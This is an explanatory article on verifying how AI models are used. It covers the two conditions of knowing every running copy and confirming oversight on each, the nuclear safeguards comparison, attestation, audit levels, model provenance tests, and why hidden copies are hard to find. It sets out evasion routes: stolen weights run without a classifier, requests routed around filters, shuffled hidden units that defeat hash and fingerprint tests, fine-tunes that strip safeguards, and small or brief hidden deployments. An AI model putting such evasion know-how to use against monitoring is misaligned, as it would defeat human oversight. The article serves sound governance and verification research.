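# Verifying how AI models are used: knowing every running copy and confirming oversight on each

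## What has to be true before anyone can verify how an AI model is used?

Verifying the use of an AI model means checking whether the people who run a finished model follow the rules on what it may do. This branch of AI governance takes much of its thinking from arms control, where states have spent decades checking one another's claims about weapons and nuclear material.

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. After training, anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model to answer questions, write code or operate other software. Engineers call this inference. A running copy is a set of the weights loaded on chips and in use, and a popular model has many running copies at once. In terms borrowed from cryptography, the prover is the party that runs the hardware and claims to comply with a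 rule, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Computation is declared if the prover has reported it to the verifier, and undeclared otherwise.

### Rules on training and rules on use

Lawmakers have so far set their numerical thresholds for training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, compares the main ones. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the developer then has extra duties. A US executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but neither threshold imposes any duty on inference.

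Rules on training are easier to verify than rules on use because a training run has a beginning, an end and a total amount of computation, and the largest runs occupy thousands of chips for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a verifier could use "compute accounting" to check them. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register, and the two sides work out whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A rule on use has no comparable total to check, because a single conversation with a single copy may break it, on any day after training ends and on any machine that holds the weights.

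Ansari argues that rules on use are nonetheless becoming more necessary because a model's abilities depend less and less on training alone. Developers get better answers from a given model by letting it reason for longer or try many times. They also give it tools and memory, and compress it to fit consumer hardware. In his hypothetical example, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in one design might need only 10^24 in a design that uses more computation at inference. If those figures are even roughly right, a model could fall far below a training-compute threshold and still have the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch.

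### Two conditions and a missing premise

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, give two examples of rules on use. One forbids using a model to make weapons, and the other requires certain safety measures to run alongside the model. Compliance with either rule is a claim about every copy of the model, that it isn't used to make weapons or that it runs with the safety measures. A single exception makes the claim false, so finding many copies that comply doesn't prove that all of them do.

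Unlike many other things a verifier may want to know, compliance with rules on use can't be checked from a single copy of a model. An evaluator needs only one copy to find out whether a model *can* design a pathogen, because every copy with the same weights has the same underlying abilities. But how people use those abilities differs from copy to copy.

Scher and Thiergart therefore state two conditions for verifying a rule on use:

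1. The verifier knows all running copies of the model.
2. Every known copy has the intended oversight applied.

Oversight here means any safety measure that the rule requires during inference, such as a log, a human approval step or a classifier (a program that reads what goes into and comes out of the model and flags prohibited content). Let C be the set of running copies, K the set of copies known to the verifier and O the set of copies under oversight. The argument is then short:

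C ⊆ K and K ⊆ O, therefore C ⊆ O.

Suppose a developer shows an auditor every machine on which it serves the model, and the classifier works on all of them. But a month earlier an employee copied the weights, and he now runs them on rented chips without a classifier. The second condition holds, but the rule is broken because C is not within K. Now suppose nobody has stolen the weights and the auditor's list is complete, but the operator sends one favoured customer's requests around the classifier. The rule is broken again, this time because K is not within O. Scher and Thiergart consider this second failure a serious practical problem too, and call it a "major hurdle" to ensure that all relevant inputs and outputs pass through the classifier.

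C ⊆ O could be true even if the first condition fails, because the thief might also run the classifier, but the verifier would have no way of confirming it. If nearly all the AI chips in the world would run the model only with its oversight, a verifier could rely on the chips and would not have to locate the copies. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach and expect it to build some confidence without giving strong guarantees, because it would still require complete coverage, now of chips rather than copies, and covering all the chips is difficult.

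Showing that C ⊆ O, meaning that every copy is under oversight, is enough to verify a rule that requires a safety measure, but many rules require more. For a rule against weapons work, the verifier must also show that the oversight itself works, or O ⊆ G, where G is the set of copies that do no weapons work. A classifier may run on every copy and still miss a request that a chemist has broken up into innocent-looking questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction more generally, between checking that a party has kept to a technical rule and working out whether the rule achieves what the policymakers wanted. The report deals with the first task and leaves the second to other research. A verifier of weapons rules has to do both, and the second is a question about the quality of the safety measure, which inspection can't answer.

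### Correct and complete: the nuclear comparison

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar pair of questions since the 1970s. Non-nuclear-weapon states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declaration. The inspectors can ask whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the material is where the state says it is, in the stated amounts, and still in peaceful use. They can also ask whether the state has left anything out, which would make the declaration incomplete.

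For about twenty years the inspectors worked mostly on the first question, visiting declared facilities and measuring declared material. In 1991 the IAEA discovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, a state whose declared sites it had been inspecting. In 1995, according to a timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021), the agency's board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should serve to verify both correctness and completeness. The agency had always had the legal authority to do this, but its inspectors had made little use of it. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* now assigns both tasks to field inspectors, who are to establish that a state has declared all its nuclear material and carries out no undeclared nuclear activities.

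Completeness has remained the harder of the two. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA could conclude for 75 of them that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. This shows how long the question of completeness can stay open even under a well-established regime with physical access, though it is not an accusation against the 61 states. The IAEA has written that nobody can deal with the completeness problem effectively without "a high level of co-operation with the State".

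The parallel with AI is fairly close. The first condition is that the list of copies is complete, and the second is that the copies on it are as the prover describes them. Baker and colleagues make the same division in verifying AI agreements, where a verifier must show that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and that no undeclared uses exist. They split the second task into accounting for everything that happens in known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. Scale is an important difference, however, because their report covers the use of thousands of AI chips over several months and deliberately excludes smaller activities. A rule about every copy has to cover smaller activities too, since a single copy runs on far fewer chips.

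*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, makes a more basic objection to the nuclear comparison. It argues that nuclear safeguards are strong because inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotope ratios and detect traces of fissile material, while AI capabilities have no physical equivalent to measure. The objection is weaker for counting chips, which are physical objects, than for measuring what a model can do. Copying is a further difficulty, because diverted uranium leaves a shortfall in a state's accounts but copying a set of weights leaves the original in place. The nuclear case is therefore useful for working out what a verifier has to show, but much less so for working out how to show it.

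### Hashes, commitments and trusted hardware

Since AI verifiers lack the nuclear inspector's instruments, most technical proposals rely on a few tools from cryptography and chip security.

A hash is a short string that a public algorithm computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, a file with one altered number gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check that they are referring to the same model weights without revealing them.

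In a commitment, the prover gives the verifier the hash of a record today and keeps the record itself. If the verifier asks for the record next year, the prover has to produce one that matches the hash, so it cannot change the record undetected. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies this idea to a whole data centre. The verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the prover must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. A committed record may still have been false from the start, and the traffic method does not cover computers that the prover never declared.

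A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that shields the code and data inside it from the owner of the machine. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's report, names NVIDIA's Confidential Computing and Apple's Secure Enclave as existing examples. Attestation gives the verifier evidence of what is running inside. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signed hash came from that chip. The weak point is the private key, because an owner who extracts it can sign any hash. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well NVIDIA's H100 chips protect their private keys, and think that existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states.

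*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes combining these tools in an attestation that ties together a hash of the weights, a hash of the filters and other policies applied during inference, the sampling settings, the serving code and the time. A verifier who received this attestation and trusted the chip would know that a particular model ran with a particular filter on a particular machine. This would mostly meet the second condition for that machine. It would help very little with the first, because a machine that sends no attestations does not appear in the verifier's records.

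### Who is checking whom

The amount of evidence needed depends on who the verifier is. A developer checking its own copies of a model needs the least, because the prover and verifier are the same organisation. It has full access to its machines and no official reason to deceive itself, although its staff may still make mistakes, break the rules or steal.

An outside auditor or regulator also has to consider that the company itself may not disclose every system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much an auditor takes on trust, and the levels differ sharply in whether an audit would find an undisclosed system.

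| Level | Length of audit | Undisclosed systems | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Missed, as is any intentional concealment | Achievable |
| AAL-2 | Months | "Shadow" systems still missed | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment found, but not deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
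| AAL-4 | Continuous | Even fairly small hidden inference jobs found | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An audit at either of the two lower levels can thus test the second condition on the systems the company presents, but it must rely on the company's word for the first. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect small hidden inference jobs and systems with their safeguards removed only at AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade". Their dates for the two upper levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and audits at the upper levels several million dollars a year, with very high uncertainty.

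Rival states are the most demanding verifiers and the most resourceful provers. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments that hold the chips themselves and spend billions of dollars on AI, and perhaps billions more on evading inspection. Against such a prover, they want verification and enforcement together to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Rival states also have more to hide from each other, so the verifier gets less access even though it needs more. Companies under domestic law tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the rules, as MIRI notes, and some of the methods designed for treaties would be excessive for them.

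Of the twenty mechanisms for governing inference that Ansari rates in his survey, fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. In rating their readiness, he assumes that the operator cooperates and that users have low to medium capability. He rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. The readiness ratings are largely his own judgement. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step less ready.

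## What counts as a running copy?

Before a verifier can list all the running copies of a model, someone has to settle what goes on the list. "Copy" can mean four things:

- a stored weights file, which sits on a disk and does nothing until someone loads it
- a replica, meaning one set of the weights loaded on chips and able to answer requests
- an instance, meaning one conversation or one run of an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools)
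- a derivative, meaning another model that someone made from the first by compressing it, by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or by training a model on its outputs

### One file, 200 replicas, 50,000 instances

A company might keep one weights file on a secure server and load the weights onto 200 groups of chips. At a busy moment, these 200 replicas might handle 50,000 conversations and agent runs, 250 on each.

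A rule against theft mostly concerns the one file, because a thief who gets it can start as many replicas as he has chips for. But each replica also holds the weights in memory, so the company has to guard 201 places, the file and the 200 replicas.

For a rule on monitoring, the important number is the number of replicas, which is 200. Every request has to go through a replica, so a classifier on all 200 covers all 50,000 instances.

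A rule on agents has to apply to each of the 50,000 agents. Agents on the same replica may have different instructions, tools and permissions, and one may break the rule while the other 249 comply. Shutting down the replica wouldn't reliably stop that agent, because its memory is largely a text record that the company's software can send to another replica.

Derivatives add to these counts. If the company compresses the model and serves the smaller version from 50 more replicas, it has two files to guard and 250 replicas to monitor.

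For most rules on use, the replica is the best unit to count, because it occupies particular chips and the operator can attach oversight to it. A running copy is therefore any replica in use, wherever it is, that runs the model or a derivative the rule covers. This definition leaves open how a verifier can tell which model a replica is running and which derivatives a rule should cover.

### Comparing hashes

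If the verifier can read the weights on a replica, a matching hash shows that they are the registered model's, but a mismatch doesn't show that they are unrelated to it. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, note that any change to the weights breaks the match, even one that leaves the model's behavior the same. For example, a neural network's layers contain thousands of small computing elements called hidden units. An evader can reorder these units and rearrange the weights accordingly, which changes the file's hash but not the model's outputs.

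A customer who reaches the model through an API (a connection over which software sends requests and receives answers) can't compute the hash, because they see only text. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models from other developers a hidden instruction saying they were Meta's LLaMA, which made identifying the models by asking them far less accurate.

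### Comparing outputs

Statistical tests compare many responses from the API with responses from a genuine copy of the model. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the provider is honest:

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x,

where P_actual is the probability that the API returns the response y, and P_spec is the probability that the advertised model would. The tester rejects the assumption if the observed responses would be very unlikely under it.

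Comparing single responses word for word is too strict. Cai and colleagues set two models to always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), which should remove randomness from the output. Across 100 queries, responses from API services still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A verifier who knows the random seed the provider used for sampling can make a much closer comparison, but customers usually don't have the seed.

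Small changes to a model are hard to detect from the text it produces. In earlier research, trained classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used the same approach to separate models from their own 8-bit versions, which store each weight less precisely, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Another test could detect a full switch to an 8-bit version of a large model, but it became useless when the provider switched only 20% of requests.

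Substituted models are harder to detect because honest providers run the same model with different settings, often without documenting them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports better detection of compressed, harmfully fine-tuned and fully replaced models than earlier methods. But *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, a company that developed a rival method, reports that an adapted version of this test never detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests once the company had calibrated it to tolerate honest variation.

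TokenRhythm's method scores how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it. It then adjusts for settings that shift the whole batch's scores and counts the responses that still look out of place. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method on closed models.

Fingerprinting identifies the known model that an endpoint most resembles. The tester sends chosen queries and compares the answers with a database. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used this method to test resellers that claim to offer access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the check, and some endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled much cheaper models. The study acknowledges that such a match is evidence of substitution but not proof.

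### Looking for a common origin

A verifier searching for derivatives needs to know whether one model descends from another, even if the two now behave differently. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this with outputs alone. They send the same T random prompts to a suspected parent f and a suspected child g, and calculate how often the two produce the same next token:

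μ = (number of prompts on which f and g agree) / T.

Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers calculate the same figure for g and each of several control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that g descends from f only if μ is significantly higher than every control figure. The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls on the more varied of their two benchmarks, fewer than 10% of the positive results were correct. With more prompts, the test identified more true descendants but also produced more false positives, because it began to detect similarities unrelated to descent.

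Tests on a model's weights are more powerful, if the verifier can get the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that training starts from random numbers. If two models were started separately, hidden unit 17 in one should be no more similar to unit 17 in the other than to any other unit. In a fine-tuned model, each unit still tends to resemble the one in the same position in the parent. The test pairs up similar units and calculates how likely it is that their positions would line up this well by chance. It identified Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 even after further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

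An evader can defeat this version by shuffling the units. The researchers therefore built a second test, which compares two sets of signals within a layer, because an evader would have to shuffle both sets in the same way. This test still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but it lacks the mathematical guarantee on false alarms.

The error rates vary with the tester's access and the type of change. The last row of the table comes from *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a tool that compares small samples of the weights.

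| Test | Material compared | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting, Zhang and colleagues | Text from six endpoints with known models | 3% | 5% |
| Comparison of output distributions, Zhang and colleagues | Text from the same endpoints | 4.67% | 18.67% |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 responses, about a tenth of them from a substitute | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | 0% to 100% depending on the substitute; median 1% |
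| Provenance from outputs, Nikolić and colleagues | Next tokens from over 600 models | 5–10% of positive verdicts | 10–20% |
| Independence test, Zhu and colleagues | Weights of 21 models | Rate chosen by the tester | None of 69 related pairs |
| Sampled weights, Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights of 15 models | None in 107 unrelated pairs | None of 13 |

Most of these figures apply to provers who aren't trying to evade the test. Nikolić and colleagues state this assumption, and *Stemma* (2026), another provenance test based on outputs, makes it too. Bin Adil and Aamir point to attacks that have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. The models were also small by current standards, and those of Nikolić and colleagues had at most 4 billion weights. The figures are therefore a fair guide to what an auditor could learn about careless companies and ordinary resellers, but probably much too optimistic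 for a rival state.

### Four hard cases

A 4-bit version of a model stores each weight in 4 bits, instead of the typical 16. It has a different hash from the original, but a verifier who has the weights can easily establish its origin. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of the model Mistral-7B and the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. A rule on use should clearly cover such versions. Otherwise an operator could escape it by compressing the model, which would reduce its ability only slightly and save money on hardware.

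Of all derivatives, a rule on weapons most needs to cover fine-tunes with the safeguards removed. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, such as its trained tendency to refuse, while controls outside the model can stay in place. Descendants also inherit their parent's weaknesses. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), hostile prompts designed for a parent model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models.

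Provenance tests usually recognise a fine-tuned model, but heavier changes can hide its origin. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several fingerprints and found that extensive fine-tuning weakened some of them. The fingerprint based on comparing weights directly, which gives a clear answer for the 4-bit copy, nearly disappeared after pruning, which removes parts of the model. A developer can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint before release. The one in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) survived merging with other models and every level of pruning tested. But a planted fingerprint can't help with models already in circulation.

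A model trained on another's outputs, known as a distilled model, is the most difficult case. It may have learned much of what the first model can do, but it has none of its weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues count such a model as independent by definition, and in Thakur and Khoury's experiments distilled models scored close to zero, like unrelated ones. Researchers have begun to look for other traces:

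- *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tries to identify the teacher by using the student's original base model as a reference.
- *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) works from the student's weights without needing the teacher's.
- Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adjust the teacher's outputs so that a student trained on them carries a detectable mark.

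Even a reliable test wouldn't settle whether a rule should cover distilled models. According to the work on reference-based detection, most leading models may already have learned from one another's outputs, so a rule covering every distilled descendant could cover most of the field. It seems better to treat a distilled model as a new model and test its abilities to decide whether it needs its own rule.

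A silent update changes a model's weights but keeps the product name, and outsiders may not notice. When TokenRhythm replaced 10% of a model's responses with ones from the model's previous release, its test detected the substitution in 69% of audits if the old release came from one provider, and in none if it came from the developer's own platform. When Zhang and colleagues switched completely between two versions of Google's Gemini, fingerprinting missed the change 6% of the time and comparing output distributions missed it 21% of the time. They also warn that an endpoint may change after it passes a test.

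A rule should identify a model by the hash of its weights, not by its product name, and require the developer to register a new hash whenever it changes the weights. This hash stays the same when the filters or hidden instructions around the model change, so the operator has to register those separately.

### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the first condition can't be met for that model. Anyone can download the file, pass it on and load it without telling anybody, so the verifier no longer knows who the provers are. A complete list of today's replicas would be out of date as soon as someone loaded another. Taking down the original page doesn't remove the files people have already downloaded. All of this also applies to stolen weights that reach the public.

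Records of public models are also poor. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. They cite an earlier count in which more than 60% of models had no parent model listed. Provenance tests could fill in many of the missing links because the weights are available to examine. The tests would show which published files descend from a given model, but not where anyone is running those files.

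Rules can still cover the decision to publish a model. Publication is a single act by a known party, and a regulator can require tests beforehand, including tests with the safeguards removed, since somebody is likely to remove them later. Rules can also cover companies that run public models for others. Ansari reviews proposals for cloud providers to check their customers' identity and keep records, and warns that a regime built only on large providers would leave other uses of public models ungoverned. Under such a regime, a verifier could confirm that every copy on a registered host runs with a classifier, but a user could avoid the classifier by running the model on their own hardware.

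## Why is it hard to know every running copy?

Even if a developer never publishes a model's weights, a verifier will struggle to find every running copy. To illustrate why, this section uses Kimi K2.5, a model with about one trillion parameters (another word for weights) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. Its weights are public, so nobody can list all its copies, but because its size is also public, it can stand in for a private model of similar size.

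### Copying leaves nothing missing

Copying a weights file does not change its size, hash or behaviour, so no one can tell from the original how many copies exist. The only evidence is traces of the copying itself, such as an access log entry or a burst of network traffic, and the person making the copy may be able to delete these or avoid leaving them.

Copying is also quick. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the file contains

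10^12 parameters × 8 bits = 8 × 10^12 bits = 1 TB.

An ordinary office connection of 1 Gbit/s carries 10^9 bits a second, so the transfer takes

8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes.

A 4-bit version takes half as long. *Kimi K2.5*, a model report on a developer's personal website, lists a version of about 247 GB, compressed to 1.8 bits, which would take 33 minutes to send over the same connection. An employee could also copy the full terabyte to a portable drive. A thief only has to steal the model once, because they can make every later copy from the stolen one, away from anything the verifier monitors.

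### Proving an absence

To show that nobody is running a hidden copy, a verifier has to rule out every place where one could be.

An empty search is only as reassuring as the search was thorough. Let p be the verifier's initial estimate of the probability that a hidden copy exists, and d the probability that the search would find such a copy. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a hidden copy exists is

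p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is 20% and d is 90%, an empty search lowers the probability to about 2%. If d is 25%, the probability only falls to about 16%.

For a hidden site, d depends heavily on size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well existing detection methods would work on sites of different sizes. It measures size in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing power of an NVIDIA H100, a leading AI chip of recent years. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that satellites can pick out. At 1,000, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The paper cites a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four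 sites below 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better than published methods. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think a verifier can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners try to hide them. As violations need less computing power, they expect methods for controlling known chips and tracking new ones to keep working fairly well, and the search for hidden chips to fail first.

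### One server is enough

The main limit on how small a hidden site can be is memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights. NVIDIA's H200 chip has 141 GB, and servers typically contain eight chips:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB.

One terabyte of weights fits on a server with eight H200s, leaving 128 GB for the conversations in progress. *Kimi K2.5* lists eight H200s for the 8-bit file, which it puts at 1.09 TB. That leaves less than 40 GB, so the server could handle fewer conversations at once. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which is too little for the 8-bit version but enough for a 4-bit one. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, says the later models Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 run on a single server of H100s or older A100s.

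Some newer models need more than one server. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, and Thunder Compute estimates that it takes up about 1.56 TB in 4-bit form. That would fit on two servers of H200s, but not on one.

A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 times as many as one of these servers. By Scher and Thiergart's figures for H100s, the site would draw about 120 MW, while the server would draw about 10 kW, roughly as much as nine American homes. If inspectors could account for 99.9% of the site's computing work, the remaining 0.1% would equal the work of 100 chips, enough to run twelve copies of Kimi K2.5. With an error this small, inspectors could confidently rule out a large training run, but they could not count copies.

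The projects that Baker and colleagues set out to verify also use far more computing than one server provides, because they run thousands of chips for months. Two thousand chips running for 90 days provide 4.3 million chip-hours, which is 22,500 times the 192 chip-hours that one server provides in a day.

Even much stricter limits would miss a single server. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calls this the most restrictive proposal in the literature. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the server running Kimi K2.5 would be at half the limit, and two servers running Kimi K3 would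 be at the limit. The limit wasn't designed for counting copies, because the treaty mainly aims to stop developers from training more advanced models and would let people keep using existing ones.

Inference also doesn't need the fast network that links the chips in a large training run. Those chips repeatedly exchange updates to the weights, and at 2 bytes per parameter, one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model is 2 TB. An inference server only has to receive and send text. If it writes 1,000 tokens a second, it sends about 4 KB a second, which a dial-up modem could carry. Scher and Thiergart describe a restriction based on this difference, in which 128 chips could exchange data freely with one another but send very little outside the group. The chips could then contribute little to a larger training run, but they could still run a model.

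Scher and Thiergart also considered whether governments could control every chip capable of running a given model. They think this may be feasible, though very difficult, if the model needs more than about 64 leading chips, and likely infeasible if it runs on consumer hardware. Kimi K2.5 needs only eight chips, so controlling every chip that could run it would be harder than for a model that needs more than 64.

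The 1.8-bit version of the model needs about 250 GB of memory and disk space combined. A well-equipped desktop computer has that much, but it would run the model slowly. The model uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so the computer has to read roughly 8 GB per token. A 1,000-token answer would take at least 80 seconds if the computer read from ordinary memory at about 100 GB a second, and nearly half an hour if it read from a fast disk at 5 GB a second. Scher and Thiergart point out that controls on data-centre chips alone could still be effective if consumer hardware is much slower. That depends on how quickly the user needs answers. Compressing a model this heavily also tends to make its answers worse.

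Models also need less hardware than before to reach a given level of ability. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed benchmark results for over 5,000 public models and found that the model size needed to score 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. That is a modest score, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the benchmarks. If the same trend held for stronger models, abilities that now need eight chips would need only one in about a year.

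### Brief use that looks ordinary

A training run that stops early fails, but a hidden copy can run for an hour and disappear. Its operator can load the weights from local disks in minutes, ask some questions, clear the chips and return them to other work. Suppose this happens for one hour a week, and inspectors check the right server at 52 random moments during the year. Each check has a 1 in 168 chance of coming at the right time, so the chance that they catch the copy at least once is

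1 − (167/168)^52 ≈ 27%.

This assumes that the inspectors already know which server to check. The operator may not own the server, since cloud companies rent them out by the hour. Ansari notes that cloud companies' identity checks suit training better than inference. A customer who trains a large model is usually easy to identify and commits to a long job, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software.

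Inspectors who do catch the server in use may not recognise the model. Two models of the same design carry out the same sequence of calculations on different numbers, so a fine-tuned version without safeguards can have exactly the same size, speed and memory use as the version the operator declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden work a verifier could rule out by metering electricity. The operator can freely choose the data and number format of the hidden work, and the meter can't identify either. Metering may limit the amount of hidden computation, but even a tight limit can leave room for one server.

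Running copies are also hard to find from outside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site of 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. The tests that tell one model from another require access to the copy, so they can't help the verifier find it.

### Staff who help to hide it

When instruments fail to detect running copies, a verifier may hope to learn about them from people who know. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowing and interviews among their methods, partly because neither needs new technology. They consider the effectiveness of both unclear, because whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie.

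A small operation needs few accomplices. If n people know about a violation and each has an independent probability q of reporting it, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 1%, a project known to 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure, while one known to five people has a 5% chance. The real chance for the group of five is probably lower, since the organiser would choose people for their loyalty.

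In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list keeping the organisation small as a way to avoid whistleblowers. They add that a determined government or company could physically or digitally prevent its staff from contacting the verifier. Regular in-person interviews would help, but inspectors can interview only the people they know about.

Ordinary security measures may not help either, because they are designed for organisations that want to protect their weights. If the organisation wants a hidden copy, the people who keep the access logs and watch the cameras work for the party under suspicion. Scher and Thiergart therefore stress that any scheme for confining the weights must work even if the developer tries to subvert it.

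### Chips that nobody has traced

A verifier who can't find the copies could look for the chips they need, but records of those chips are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think many of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total, although it had looked only for large ones.

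These counts are uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had added around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world total, to its category for other owners. The correction was about as large as the number of chips Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for.

Estimates of smuggling focus on China because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips there. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published an early estimate (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate and also includes one by the publication ChinaTalk.

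| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. It comes from two calculations. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the estimated sales of each. The two gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both drew on CNAS's work, so the three estimates in the table are not fully independent. The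 largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

Two alleged schemes account for nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Fortune (2026) reports that in one of them, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with masterminding a $2.5 billion operation. Running a hidden copy of a model takes far less hardware than that. Fortune also describes a Florida case in which prosecutors said a fake property company was a front for sending 400 A100 chips to China. Those chips are a tiny share of the estimated total smuggled, but they would fill 50 eight-chip servers.

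None of these figures is an estimate of hidden copies, because most untraced chips probably do ordinary commercial work and a hidden copy can run on a properly registered chip. The Chinese government may also know about chips that American officials have lost track of. But the figures show how many chips a verifier would have to account for. Epoch AI's central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. If inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 1% would still fill more than 500 servers.

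### Does a small hidden copy matter?

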